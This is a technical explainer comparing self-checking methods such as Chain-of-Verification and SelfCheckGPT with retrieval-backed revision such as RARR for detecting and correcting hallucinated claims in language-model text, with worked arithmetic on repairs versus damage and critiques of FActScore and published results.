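# Self-checking without retrieval and retrieval-backed revision of generated text

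## What the two approaches are and how to count their successes and errors

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting one piece of text after another from patterns in its training data, and the result reads fluently whether or not it is true. A model asked for a biography of a minor footballer may get the birth year and club right but add a prize that never existed. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. One response is to check the text after the model has written it, and there are two main ways to do this. Self-checking uses only the model that wrote the text, without search or human help. Retrieval-backed revision looks for evidence, usually on the web or in Wikipedia, and edits the text to agree with it.

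Both approaches start from a draft, the text as the model first wrote it, and treat it as a collection of claims, which are single factual statements that can each be true or false. A sentence is too large a unit because it can contain both true and false claims. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people broke ChatGPT-written biographies into pieces of information and found an average of 4.4 per sentence. In 40% of sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the facts but not others.

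The rate of false claims varies with the subject and with a claim's position in the text. Wikipedia supported about 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the most widely documented people in that study and 16% of its claims about the rarest. Claims late in a biography were also less accurate than claims near the start. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which training data repeat often, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones. Rare facts are the harder problem. When a fact appears only a few times in the training data, the model will still produce an answer, typically a plausible one, such as a similar name in place of the right one.

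### Four shared steps

Most systems of either kind work in four steps. The model writes a draft. A prompted model turns the draft's claims into questions, so the claim that the Mexican-American War lasted from 1846 to 1848 becomes "When did the Mexican-American War start and end?" The system answers the questions, and a model rewrites the draft wherever an answer conflicts with it.

The two approaches differ at the third step. In Chain-of-Verification, a self-checking method introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), the same model answers the questions from memory, meaning what it learned in training. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built a system of the same name that sends the questions to Google Search and compares the draft with the passages it retrieves. Some self-checking methods skip the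 questions and sample the whole text again several times, also from memory, on the theory that invented details will vary between samples.

Self-checking can correct an error only when the model gets a fact wrong in the draft but right when asked about it separately. This does happen, but it is probably least common for rare facts, where most of the errors are. Search does not have this limit, but it can fail because no page covers the fact, the search returns the wrong page, or the page itself is wrong.

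### Finding an error and fixing it

Detection means flagging a claim as wrong, and correction means replacing it with a correct one. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024 and identified detection as the bottleneck. Models can generally refine an answer when given reliable feedback, but they struggle to produce such feedback on their own work, except on a few favourable kinds of task.

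For factual claims, though, feedback has to include more than whether the claim is true, because knowing that a birth year is wrong does not supply the right one. In a small experiment, Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to edit its own biographies and scored how well the words it added matched those a human editor had added, with 100 as a perfect match. Working from memory, ChatGPT scored 6.8. When the prompt also listed which facts were true and which were false, which amounts to perfect detection, the score rose only to 10.0. With the same labels plus passages from Wikipedia, it reached 28.3. The measure penalizes good corrections that use different words, but the comparison between conditions still holds.

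A model can correct more errors than it detects. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong and corrected 45, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of 148 but corrected 43. Li used separate prompts for the two tasks, so a model asked to check and fix its work could solve the problem again and reach the right answer without noticing the original error. The models are old, and the paper is a single-author preprint. Li also tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of true claims that the checker flags as wrong.

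### Truth, attribution and FActScore

A claim has attribution if an identified source supports it, but that source may be wrong or out of date. Gao and colleagues make this point about their own system. One of their test passages contained the claim that California produces the most peaches of any American state. Searching with that sentence found an article that agreed, but searching with the neutral question of which state produces the most peaches found a newer article in which South Carolina had moved into first place. Whether the claim has attribution therefore depends on which article the system reads, even though the facts are the same. A retrieval-backed reviser brings a draft into line with the evidence it finds, and whether that makes the draft more accurate depends on whether the evidence is correct and current.

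The most common yardstick for long texts inherits the complication. FActScore, the measure Min and colleagues introduced, is the share of a text's claims that a chosen reference source supports:

FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims in the text

A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it answered. Min and colleagues prompted models for biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They note that the measure assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well. But when the team searched the whole web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, they found support for three, so FActScore counts some true claims about obscure subjects as errors. Checking by hand cost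 $4 a biography, so the team also built an automatic version, in which a model judges each claim using retrieved Wikipedia passages. Its mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, which brings its average close to the human one, but it is less dependable on any single claim.

FActScore measures precision, the share of a text's claims that are correct, but not recall, the share of the facts the text should include that it does include. A model can therefore raise its score by saying less. A biography that gives only name, nationality and profession may well score 100%. Prompts that the model declines to answer are left out of the average. In the 2023 comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had about the same FActScore, but GPT-4 stated 61 facts per biography to ChatGPT's 37 and declined less often. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside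 the score. This matters a good deal for revision systems, because deleting a doubtful claim is the easiest way to deal with it.

### Counting repairs and damage

What a revision system does to a draft comes down to two flows, false claims that become true and true claims that become false. Suppose a draft has C true claims and W false ones. The checker catches a share r of the false claims, and the reviser puts right a share g of those. That repairs W × r × g claims. The checker also raises false alarms on a share f of the true claims, and a share h of these false alarms ends with the reviser ruining the claim by writing something false in its place. That costs C × f × h claims. After revision the number of true claims is

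C(1 − fh) + Wrg

and the revision has helped only if Wrg is larger than Cfh.

Suppose a draft has 30 true claims and 10 false ones, and let r = 0.6, f = 0.1 and g = h = 2/3. The checker flags six false claims, and the reviser corrects four of them. The checker also flags three true claims, and the reviser makes two of them false. The revised text has 30 − 2 + 4 = 32 true claims out of 40. If the system instead deletes every flagged claim, it removes six false claims and three true ones, leaving 27 true claims out of 31. Deletion gives higher precision than replacement but leaves five fewer true claims.

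The same system next receives a better draft, with 38 true claims and 2 false ones. The right-hand column below shows averages over many such drafts.

| | Draft with 30 true, 10 false | Draft with 38 true, 2 false |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 30 of 40 true (75%) | 38 of 40 true (95%) |
| Flagged claims replaced | 32 of 40 true (80%) | 36.3 of 40 true (91%) |
| Flagged claims deleted | 27 of 31 true (87%) | 34.2 of 35 true (98%) |

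Replacement now does net harm. It repairs 0.8 of a claim per draft and ruins about 2.5, because the draft has only two false claims to catch and many true ones to flag by mistake. Even if the checker caught both false claims and the reviser fixed them, replacement would gain two claims and still lose 2.5. For the system in the example, replacement breaks even at six true claims for every false one, or when a draft is about 86% true.

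Deletion, by contrast, raises precision whenever r is larger than f, however good the draft was. In the right-hand column, it raises the score from 95% to 98% while removing 3.8 true claims, so a system that mostly deletes can increase FActScore on almost any draft.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for whole answers. The correction rate (rg here) has to exceed the corruption rate (fh) multiplied by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which is 3 when 75% of answers are right and 19 when 95% are. In one of Reitich's experiments, accuracy fell even though the correction rate was higher than the corruption rate. Llama 3.2, a small open model, solved 419 of 500 arithmetic problems on its own, then tried all 500 again with a worked solution from another model, Mistral, in the prompt. It corrected 40% of its wrong answers and spoiled 27% of its right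 ones. Because most of its answers had been right, it made 32 repairs and 114 new errors, which lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%.

The same pattern appears when models revise their own work. *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, includes a test of self-correction on five models that do not reason at length before answering. Revision improved 233 answers and worsened 342. The loss was largest on easy questions (2.6%) and smallest on hard ones (1.1%), as expected if the damage depends on how many answers were right to begin with. About 70% of the worsened answers resulted from false alarms, in which the model found fault with an answer that had none. Newer models can fix more errors than they introduce, but they still introduce some. In *SIRIS* (2026), models decide whether a recommendation from a flawed simulator should stand and then review that decision. GPT-5.6 Sol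 corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. Neither test covers factual claims in prose, so they illustrate the arithmetic better than they indicate the likely rates for such claims.

Most papers that keep these flows separate merge the four rates into two. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), for instance, uses a RecoveryRate, equal to rg, and a HarmRate, equal to fh. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) makes much the same split. Keeping all four rates is useful when comparing self-checking with retrieval, because a better checker changes r and f, a better reviser changes g and h, and retrieved text might improve either checking or revising. A single accuracy figure for the checker is not enough. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), most models distinguished right answers from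 wrong ones with 60–80% accuracy, but self-correction still broke more answers than it fixed.

Two cautions apply to the formula. First, some experiments use an oracle label, the known right answer, to leave correct answers unrevised. This sets f to zero by design. Kamoi and colleagues object because no deployed system has the label and the results leave out the harm from false alarms. Second, a model's rates are not constant. Reitich found that rates measured on one mix of problems could give poor predictions for another. The example above holds r and g fixed while the draft improves, which may overstate the benefit of revision, since the few errors left in a good draft could well be harder to correct. Li's strongest model, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected 5 of its 30 mistakes, a lower rate than either weaker model achieved. Thirty mistakes are too few to establish a pattern, but if the pattern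 is real, revision does even worse on good drafts than the right-hand column shows.

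## How Chain-of-Verification makes a model question its own draft

Dhuliawala and colleagues, a team at Meta AI and ETH Zürich, illustrate their method with a list that ChatGPT got wrong in 2023. They asked it to name some politicians born in New York, and it wrongly included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. Rewording the request produced a slightly different list with the same two mistakes. But when they asked where each person was born, ChatGPT correctly placed Clinton in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston. The model had written a list that contradicted birthplaces it could produce correctly. Chain-of-Verification gets these separate answers and uses them to repair the draft.

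The same model performs every step. It first drafts an answer, then is given the request and the draft and prompted to write verification questions. It chooses the wording itself, and for this list it writes "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and a similar question for each of the other names. It then answers the questions, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Donald Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. The last prompt contains the draft, the questions and the answers, and the model uses them to write a revised list that keeps Trump, drops Clinton and Bloomberg, and includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

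The experiments used Llama 65B, a Meta model from early 2023 that had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt opened with a few worked examples for it to imitate. In the biography examples for the final step, the verification answers appear under the words "From another source", and the revised passage keeps what the draft and those answers agree on. These examples probably affect the results considerably, because a model that imitates them will tend to drop a claim that its own answer contradicts rather than look for the correct fact.

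### What the model can see when it answers

A language model's predictions depend on everything in its prompt. If the prompt contains a draft that lists Bloomberg among politicians born in New York, "New York" becomes a more probable answer to "Where was Bloomberg born?", whatever the model learned about him in training. The check then repeats the error it should catch. Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four versions of the method, which differ in what the prompt contains at each step.

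| Variant | In the prompt when the model answers a question | Where the model compares answers with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its earlier answers | In the final rewrite |
| Two-step | The questions and its earlier answers | In the final rewrite |
| Factored | One question | In the final rewrite |
| Factor+revise | One question | In a separate prompt for each question, before the final rewrite |

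In the joint variant, a single prompt produces both the questions and the answers, so the draft stays in view throughout. The two-step variant moves the answers to a new prompt without the draft. The model can no longer copy from the draft, but its answer to one question can still influence its answer to the next. Factored verification removes that influence too by giving every question its own prompt. It takes more prompts, though they can run in parallel. (A different method with almost the same name, from *Factored Verification* (2023), compares summaries of academic papers with the abstracts they cite, so it relies on outside text.)

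Factor+revise adds an explicit step that compares the draft with the answers to the verification questions. For each question, another prompt gives the model the original fact, the question and its answer, and the model labels the fact consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. The model then uses these labels in the final rewrite. Without this step, it has to detect conflicts while composing the new text.

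The cross-check can raise a false alarm when the verification question tests a different fact from the one in the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a draft that says the Mexican-American War followed the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The verification question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, the model answers 1836, and the cross-check is supposed to report an inconsistency. But Texas seceded in 1836 and joined the United States in 1845, so both dates are right.

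### Results on lists

The simplest test had 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", which the team generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The team measured precision rather than recall because Wikidata has around 600 right names for a typical question and Llama 65B gave only three or four. Precision rose from 0.17 for the drafts to 0.36 after two-step verification. The average number of wrong names per question fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

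Across all 56 questions, the method reduced the number of wrong names from about 165 to 38 and the number of right names from 33 to 21. If the revision added no names, it removed 77% of the wrong ones and 36% of the right ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right names relatively small. The 12 lost are few compared with the 127 wrong names removed, but they are more than a third of the right names in the drafts. The trade was attractive because most of the drafted names were wrong. On a list of 100 names with 90 right, the same two rates would raise precision from 90% to 96% but remove about 40 names, some 32 of them correct.

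A harder test used 55 questions made from Wikipedia category names, such as Mexican animated horror films or endemic orchids of Vietnam. Factored verification raised precision from 0.12 to 0.22. However, the counts printed beside these results do not match them. The two-step variant is listed with 0.50 right names and 0.52 wrong names per question, which would give a precision of 0.49, but its stated precision is 0.21. The Wikidata figures are consistent with one another, so they are safer to rely on.

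Both tests support the idea that hiding the draft helps. Moving from joint to two-step verification raised precision from 0.29 to 0.36 on Wikidata and from 0.15 to 0.21 on the harder lists. But verification also helped when the draft was visible. The joint variant raised Wikidata precision from 0.17 to 0.29, more than half of the total gain. Separating the questions from each other made no clear difference. The factored variant scored 0.32 on Wikidata, below two-step, and 0.22 on the harder lists, slightly above two-step. The Wikidata gap comes to about six wrong names in the whole test and may well be chance.

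### Open questions and yes/no questions

Removing the draft from the prompt helps less if the verification question repeats the draft's claim, as in "Was Bloomberg born in New York?" On the harder lists, Dhuliawala and colleagues compared yes/no questions like this with open ones such as "Where was Bloomberg born?" Under factored verification, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. Under joint verification, it was 0.15 with both, as one would expect if the draft had already supplied the claim. Yes/no questions built from a fixed template did worse than either, at 0.16 factored and 0.13 joint.

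These are small differences on a small test. The revised lists held about two names each, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.19 is three or four names in total. The team's ChatGPT examples are more persuasive about the mechanism. Asked for the birth date of Fumio Kishida, then prime minister of Japan, the model correctly gave July 29, 1957, but it said yes when asked whether he was born on July 27. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, and in the same reply said he was born at a hospital in Washington.

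### How much the model knew already

Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that the gains come from a model answering short questions more accurately than it writes long answers. Their main evidence comes from the Wikidata lists. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's drafts were right, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the verification questions about those names.

The 17% and 70% figures measure different tasks, so they don't show a rise in accuracy. For the list, the model is given a city and a profession and has to name a person who fits both, while for a verification question it is given a person and has to name the birthplace. Biographical text nearly always gives the birthplace next to the name, but far less text groups politicians by where they were born, so the second task is probably easier for any model trained on such text. A model could answer 70% of the birthplace questions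 correctly and still be bad at making lists, without having been careless.

The 70% figure doesn't measure how often the model catches errors, because it pools results for names that belong on the list and names that don't. If the model answers that Bloomberg was born in Chicago, the answer is wrong but still correctly removes him from a list of people born in New York. The same mistake about Trump removes a name that belongs there. And since 83% of the listed names were wrong, a checker that rejected every name would have judged 83% of them correctly. The model's performance therefore needs to be measured separately for right and wrong names.

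The counts before and after revision suggest that the method performed about as well as the model's memory for birthplaces allowed. Suppose the model answers 70% of the birthplace questions correctly for both the right and the wrong names. It would then give a wrong birthplace for 30% of the right names, and the revision would drop most of those. It actually dropped 36% of the right names, which is close. Among the wrong names, a correct answer always exposes the mistake and an incorrect answer sometimes does, so the revision should remove at least 70%. It removed 77%. This estimate is crude because it ignores errors about profession and mistakes in the final rewrite.

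The comparison shows that simple questions could draw out knowledge that Llama 65B had but its lists failed to reflect. It does not show that the model is more reliable about the same fact when asked about it separately. A direct test would be to pick a claim from a draft, such as a birth year in a biography, ask for that birth year in a fresh prompt, and compare the two error rates. With lists, the question can always reverse the task, so that the model checks a given item instead of coming up with one. This is one reason why *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025), following Kamoi and colleagues, treats lists as a special case for self-correction.

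### Short answers and biographies

The next test, MultiSpanQA, contains questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. The team used 418 of them and gave the model no documents. They scored the answers with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Factored verification raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.48, precision from 0.40 to 0.50, and recall from 0.38 to 0.46.

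The rise in recall is the paper's most encouraging result because deletion alone cannot raise recall, so the revised answers must have included correct items that the drafts lacked. Hiding the draft brought only a modest gain here, since the joint variant reached an F1 of 0.46 with the same precision as the factored one.

For longer text, the team used the biography prompts and FActScore measure from Min and colleagues. Factor+revise raised the score from 55.9 to 71.4, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That works out to roughly 8.8 supported facts per biography, down from 9.3, and 3.5 unsupported ones, down from 7.3.

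| | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported facts (approx.) | Unsupported facts (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

On this estimate, factor+revise removed 3.8 unsupported facts per biography and 0.5 supported ones, a much better trade-off than on the Wikidata lists. The other two variants lost more supported facts (1.5 to 1.8) and left more unsupported ones in place. For biographies, the cross-check seems to have mattered more than hiding the draft. Going from joint to factored added 2.9 points, and the cross-check added another 7.7. Dhuliawala and colleagues tried the cross-check only on biographies, so we don't know whether it would have kept some of the correct names that were lost from the lists.

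The counts are approximate because FActScore is an average of percentages, and biographies differ in length. Take two biographies, one with 10 facts that are all supported and one with 30 facts of which 10 are supported. The average score is 67% and the average length is 20 facts, which multiply to 13.3 supported facts. The true average is 10. In general,

average supported facts = average facts × average score + covariance of the two

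and the covariance is negative when longer biographies score worse. Dhuliawala and colleagues do not report it. The fall of 3.8 unsupported facts is large enough that the conclusion should survive, but the loss of half a supported fact is not. The real loss could be zero or more than one. The figures are also net, so a supported fact that the rewrite added would hide one that it removed.

### Comparison with search, and weaknesses of the test

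With the cross-check, Llama 65B scored higher on biographies than ChatGPT (58.7) and PerplexityAI (61.6), an assistant that searches the web before it answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues present beating a search-backed system from memory alone as a striking result. When they split the scores by how well known the subject was, though, PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts, which Llama often hasn't memorized, and Chain-of-Verification did better on more common ones.

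The systems also wrote very different amounts. PerplexityAI averaged 40.8 facts per biography, about 25 of them supported, while the revised Llama biographies averaged 12.3, about nine of them supported. Min and colleagues found that claims near the start of a biography are more often right, which gives shorter texts an advantage. The Chain-of-Verification team checked for this by cutting the output of another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, and its score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7. But at the 4.4 facts per sentence that Min and colleagues counted for ChatGPT, ten sentences hold over 40 facts, so the check doesn't show how PerplexityAI would score if it had to stop after 12. This problem affects the comparison with Llama's own drafts less, since those averaged 16.6 facts.

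A bigger gap is that no baseline used as much computation as Chain-of-Verification. A biography with 17 claims needs about 17 prompts to answer the questions and 17 more for the cross-checks, besides those that write the draft, plan the questions and produce the final text. The baselines wrote each answer once. Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried asking a model to think step by step, which gave worse results, but they used Llama 2 70B Chat, not Llama 65B. A fairer baseline would sample many drafts from Llama 65B and keep only the claims that recur. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the questions and how much from prompting the model about 40 times.

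A different variant scored best on each test: two-step on Wikidata, factored on MultiSpanQA, and factor+revise on biographies. Using any one variant throughout would have given slightly worse results on at least some tests.

The method itself used no search, but a Llama-based judge scored the biographies using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. This is a reasonable way to measure the result, but the 15.5-point gain in FActScore is a gain in agreement with those passages, as assessed by the judge. If the reviser dropped a true claim that Wikipedia omits, the score went up.

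Scores from such judges may be unreliable. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested five training methods meant to reduce false claims. Changing the evidence source or the judging model affected the scores more than any of the methods did. FActScore and similar measures also give credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the request. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the methods that wrote long answers. The paper did not test Chain-of-Verification, and comparing a draft with its revision under one judge is more reliable than using a single score. Still, the entire gain on biographies is about as large as the upper end of that range, so a human check of even a few dozen revised biographies would have been useful.

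### Tests on newer models

Llama 65B is now an old model, and later tests of Chain-of-Verification had weaker and more mixed results. None of the later tests described here repeats the original tests on lists or biographies, and most use simpler versions of the method, so they are not strict replications.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, applied Chain-of-Verification to a range of models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. On HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, average accuracy rose by 2.3 points to 83.0%. Simply telling the models to reason step by step before answering raised it slightly more, by 2.5 points. On a test of common sense, Chain-of-Verification lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. For a mathematics test, the paper lists one model call per answer for Chain-of-Verification. If the other tests used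 the same set-up, these results came from the joint variant, the weakest of the four in the original experiments.

The largest gain that Tie and colleagues report is on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Their results table shows accuracy rising from 18.6% to 37.4%, though their text puts the gain at 23.2 points instead of 18.9. GPQA normally offers four choices, so blind guessing should score about 25%. A baseline below that suggests a problem with the plain prompt or the scoring, and part of the improvement may come from fixing that problem rather than from checking facts.

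Tie and colleagues also measured repairs and damage separately, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reviser. On HotpotQA, Chain-of-Verification corrected 52.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Claude already answered 88.3% of these questions correctly in their tests. At those rates, out of 1,000 questions, the method would correct about 61 of the 117 wrong answers and spoil about 59 of the 883 right ones, for a net gain of about two. The gain is small because good drafts contain far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. The answers in this experiment came from a mixture of models, so the rates for Claude's own answers could differ.

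The most direct evidence on models from 2026 comes from chemistry. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested Chain-of-Verification on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Among the answers that gave a definite value, the share of wrong molecular formulas went from 21.7% to 18.8%, and errors about crystal symmetry went from 5.8% to 6.0%. Errors about formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, went from 31.3% to 29.5% after a correction for minus signs that the scoring software had misread. Polat and colleagues regard these results as essentially no improvement, even though the method uses four model calls per answer instead of one. When their own system supplied the correct value from a database, formula errors fell to 4%.

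These results fit the explanation given above for the Wikidata lists. The molecular formula of a drug is a single fact, and a question that checks it is close to the one the model has just answered, with no easier way to ask it. The errors were also concentrated where memory is weakest, with no wrong formulas for the best-known compounds and 58% wrong for the most recent ones. The strongest models had little to gain on formulas because, before any checking, GPT-5.5 got only 1% of them wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 got 10%, against 46% for Qwen3-235B.

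That still doesn't fairly test the method at its best. Polat and colleagues' version produces all the answers in one call, much like the two-step variant, and it lacks the separate cross-checks that helped most with biographies. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* used the factored variant as a baseline for reasoning problems, on the grounds that a model that can't see its draft is more likely to catch its errors than to rationalize them. The obvious experiment still to run is to test the method on a long biography from a current model, with one prompt per question and one per comparison.

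Rewriting can also change text for reasons unrelated to truth. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) applied Chain-of-Verification to programming problems and short stories with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Most of the models produced more varied work with the method. In programming, the smallest Llama model's use of techniques absent from human solutions rose by up to 12.5% over its baseline, while the share of programs that were correct and obeyed the constraints barely changed. Variety may be welcome in a story, but in a factual text it would be a reason to compare the revision with the draft line by line.

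### Training the habit into the model

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFY, a method that trains a model to question its own answers to short factual questions instead of prompting it to do so. For each training question, the model gives an answer, answers a related verification question without seeing its first answer, and then answers the original question again. A judge model decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. The team joins these stages into one worked example, which ends in an answer if the two agree and in a refusal if they do not, and trains the model on thousands of such examples. Some stages contain false statements, so the team excludes those from what the model learns to reproduce but keeps the questions and the final judgment.

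Altinisik and colleagues compared this with self-consistency, which samples several answers and refuses when they disagree. The table gives the percentage of trivia questions from the TriviaQA test that each model answered correctly and incorrectly. The models refused to answer the rest. The VeriFY column shows the version that excludes only the false stages.

| | Before training (right / wrong) | Self-consistency (right / wrong) | VeriFY (right / wrong) |
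|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.3 / 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 60.9 / 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.0 / 10.1 |

For Gemma, VeriFY keeps more right answers than self-consistency and lets fewer wrong ones through. For Qwen and Llama, it keeps more of both, so the better method depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The two methods differ sharply on Llama, where self-consistency removes most of the errors but also more than a quarter of the right answers. The percentage of right answers falls in every row, so the models have learned when to withhold an answer and do not, on balance, replace wrong answers with right ones.

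VeriFY also differs from Chain-of-Verification in its use of known right answers during training, which are outside information even though the finished model uses none. Another difference is that the finished model writes the whole sequence in one pass, so its first answer is in its context when it answers the verification question, as in the joint variant. Training may teach the model to ignore that answer, since the model could not see it in the training examples. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes the adoption of a similar training method for an Arabic language model as an extension of the developers' earlier work on teaching the model to decline questions it cannot answer.

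## How SelfCheckGPT compares a draft with other samples from the same model

Chain-of-Verification checks a draft by asking the model separate questions about it. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) instead has the model write the whole text 20 more times from the same prompt, then looks for sentences in the draft that the other versions don't support. The method detects errors but doesn't revise the draft.

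SelfCheckGPT can work because of how a model picks its words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Nearly all the probability after "Lionel Messi is a" falls on "footballer", so almost every sample will contain that word. But after "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so one sample may say "carpenter" and another "judge". Manakul and colleagues therefore expect samples to agree on what the model learned in training and to diverge on what it invents. A claim's sampling consistency is the extent to which the samples agree with it. Measuring it requires only the model's text, which mattered in 2023 because ChatGPT did not show users its word probabilities.

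### From samples to a score

In the original experiments, the model writes the draft at temperature 0, a setting that makes it favour the most probable words. It writes the 20 samples at temperature 1, which lets it choose more freely. A scorer then compares each sentence of the draft with each sample and gives the pair a number between 0 (consistent) and 1 (inconsistent). The sentence's score is the average over the N samples:

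S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) ÷ N

The two most accurate scorers compute each x differently. The entailment scorer is a small model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Manakul and colleagues drop the "neither" option and set x to contradiction's share of the remaining probability. The prompt scorer is a large language model that answers yes or no when asked whether the sample supports the sentence. A yes sets x to 0, a no sets it to 1 and any other reply sets it to 0.5.

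Suppose a draft says that Ada Renwick, an imaginary architect, designed the Harwick town library in 1931. The table shows how that claim scores against five invented samples.

| What the sample says | Prompt scorer | Entailment scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Renwick designed the library in 1931 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Renwick designed the library in 1938 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Only her schooling and a bridge, with no mention of the library | 1 | 0.50 |
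| Another architect designed the library | 1 | 0.90 |
| Renwick designed the library in 1931 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.49 |

If the system flags every claim that scores above 0.5, the prompt scorer flags this claim and the entailment scorer doesn't. They differ because the third sample doesn't mention the library. The prompt scorer counts that omission as a lack of support, just as it would a contradiction. The entailment scorer has no good way to score an omission once the "neither" option is removed, so its 0.50 is close to arbitrary.

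Manakul and colleagues also tried three simpler scorers. BERTScore measures how similar a sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample. Another scorer generates multiple-choice questions about the draft and counts how often a question-answering model's answer changes when it uses a sample instead of the draft. The third, which takes the least compute, counts words across all the samples and scores a sentence by its rarest word.

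### The WikiBio test

To test the scorers, the team had GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2022, write Wikipedia-style articles on 238 subjects from WikiBio, a collection of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia biographies. They chose subjects from the longest fifth of the entries to avoid very obscure people. Annotators labelled 761 of the 1,908 sentences (40%) wholly invented, 631 (33%) partly wrong and 516 (27%) accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and where they disagreed the team used the harsher label. Their agreement on whether a sentence contained any error was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

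The main measure, AUC-PR, is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging a sentence changes. Random scoring would get an AUC-PR equal to the percentage of sentences in the class being detected, which is 73 for false sentences. The prompt scorer reached 93.4 and the entailment scorer 92.5. GPT-3's own word probabilities, averaged over the sentence, reached 83.2, only about 10 points above chance.

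The team also averaged the sentence scores in each passage and compared the averages with the human labels. The correlation was 0.78 for the prompt scorer and 0.57 for GPT-3's probabilities. One model's uncertainty was a poor guide to what another model had made up. When the team replaced GPT-3's word probabilities with LLaMA-30B's, the correlation fell to 0.22, and with GPT-NeoX's it was negative.

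For the prompt scorer's results, GPT-3 wrote the draft and the samples but ChatGPT compared them, so this wasn't pure self-checking. In a smaller run with four samples, the correlation was 0.76 with ChatGPT as the judge and 0.73 with GPT-3. The two judges gave different answers on 18% of the sentence-sample pairs, so judging whether a sample supports a sentence was itself a source of error. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few samples, since going from four to 20 raised ChatGPT's correlation only from 0.76 to 0.78.

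With 20 samples, checking an eight-sentence article requires generating 20 extra articles and making 160 yes/no judgments. Manakul and colleagues estimated that judging the whole test set cost about $20 with ChatGPT and $200 with GPT-3. They suggest the entailment scorer as the practical choice because it is nearly as accurate and doesn't need a large model to make the comparisons.

### What a reference passage adds

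One SelfCheckGPT experiment helps show whether evidence is worth retrieving. It kept the scorers but replaced the 20 samples with a single reference text, the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. Each cell below gives the result with self-samples, then with the reference. The second column reports a harder test, finding wholly invented sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not wholly invented. The last column gives the correlation multiplied by 100.

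| Scorer | False sentences | Invented sentences in mixed passages | True sentences | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | – |
| BERTScore | 82.0 / 81.3 | 46.0 / 40.6 | 44.2 / 49.2 | 58.2 / 58.7 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.3 / 84.2 | 40.1 / 45.4 | 48.1 / 52.0 | 61.1 / 57.3 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 / 80.4 | 41.0 / 31.5 | 58.5 / 40.5 | 64.7 / 28.7 |
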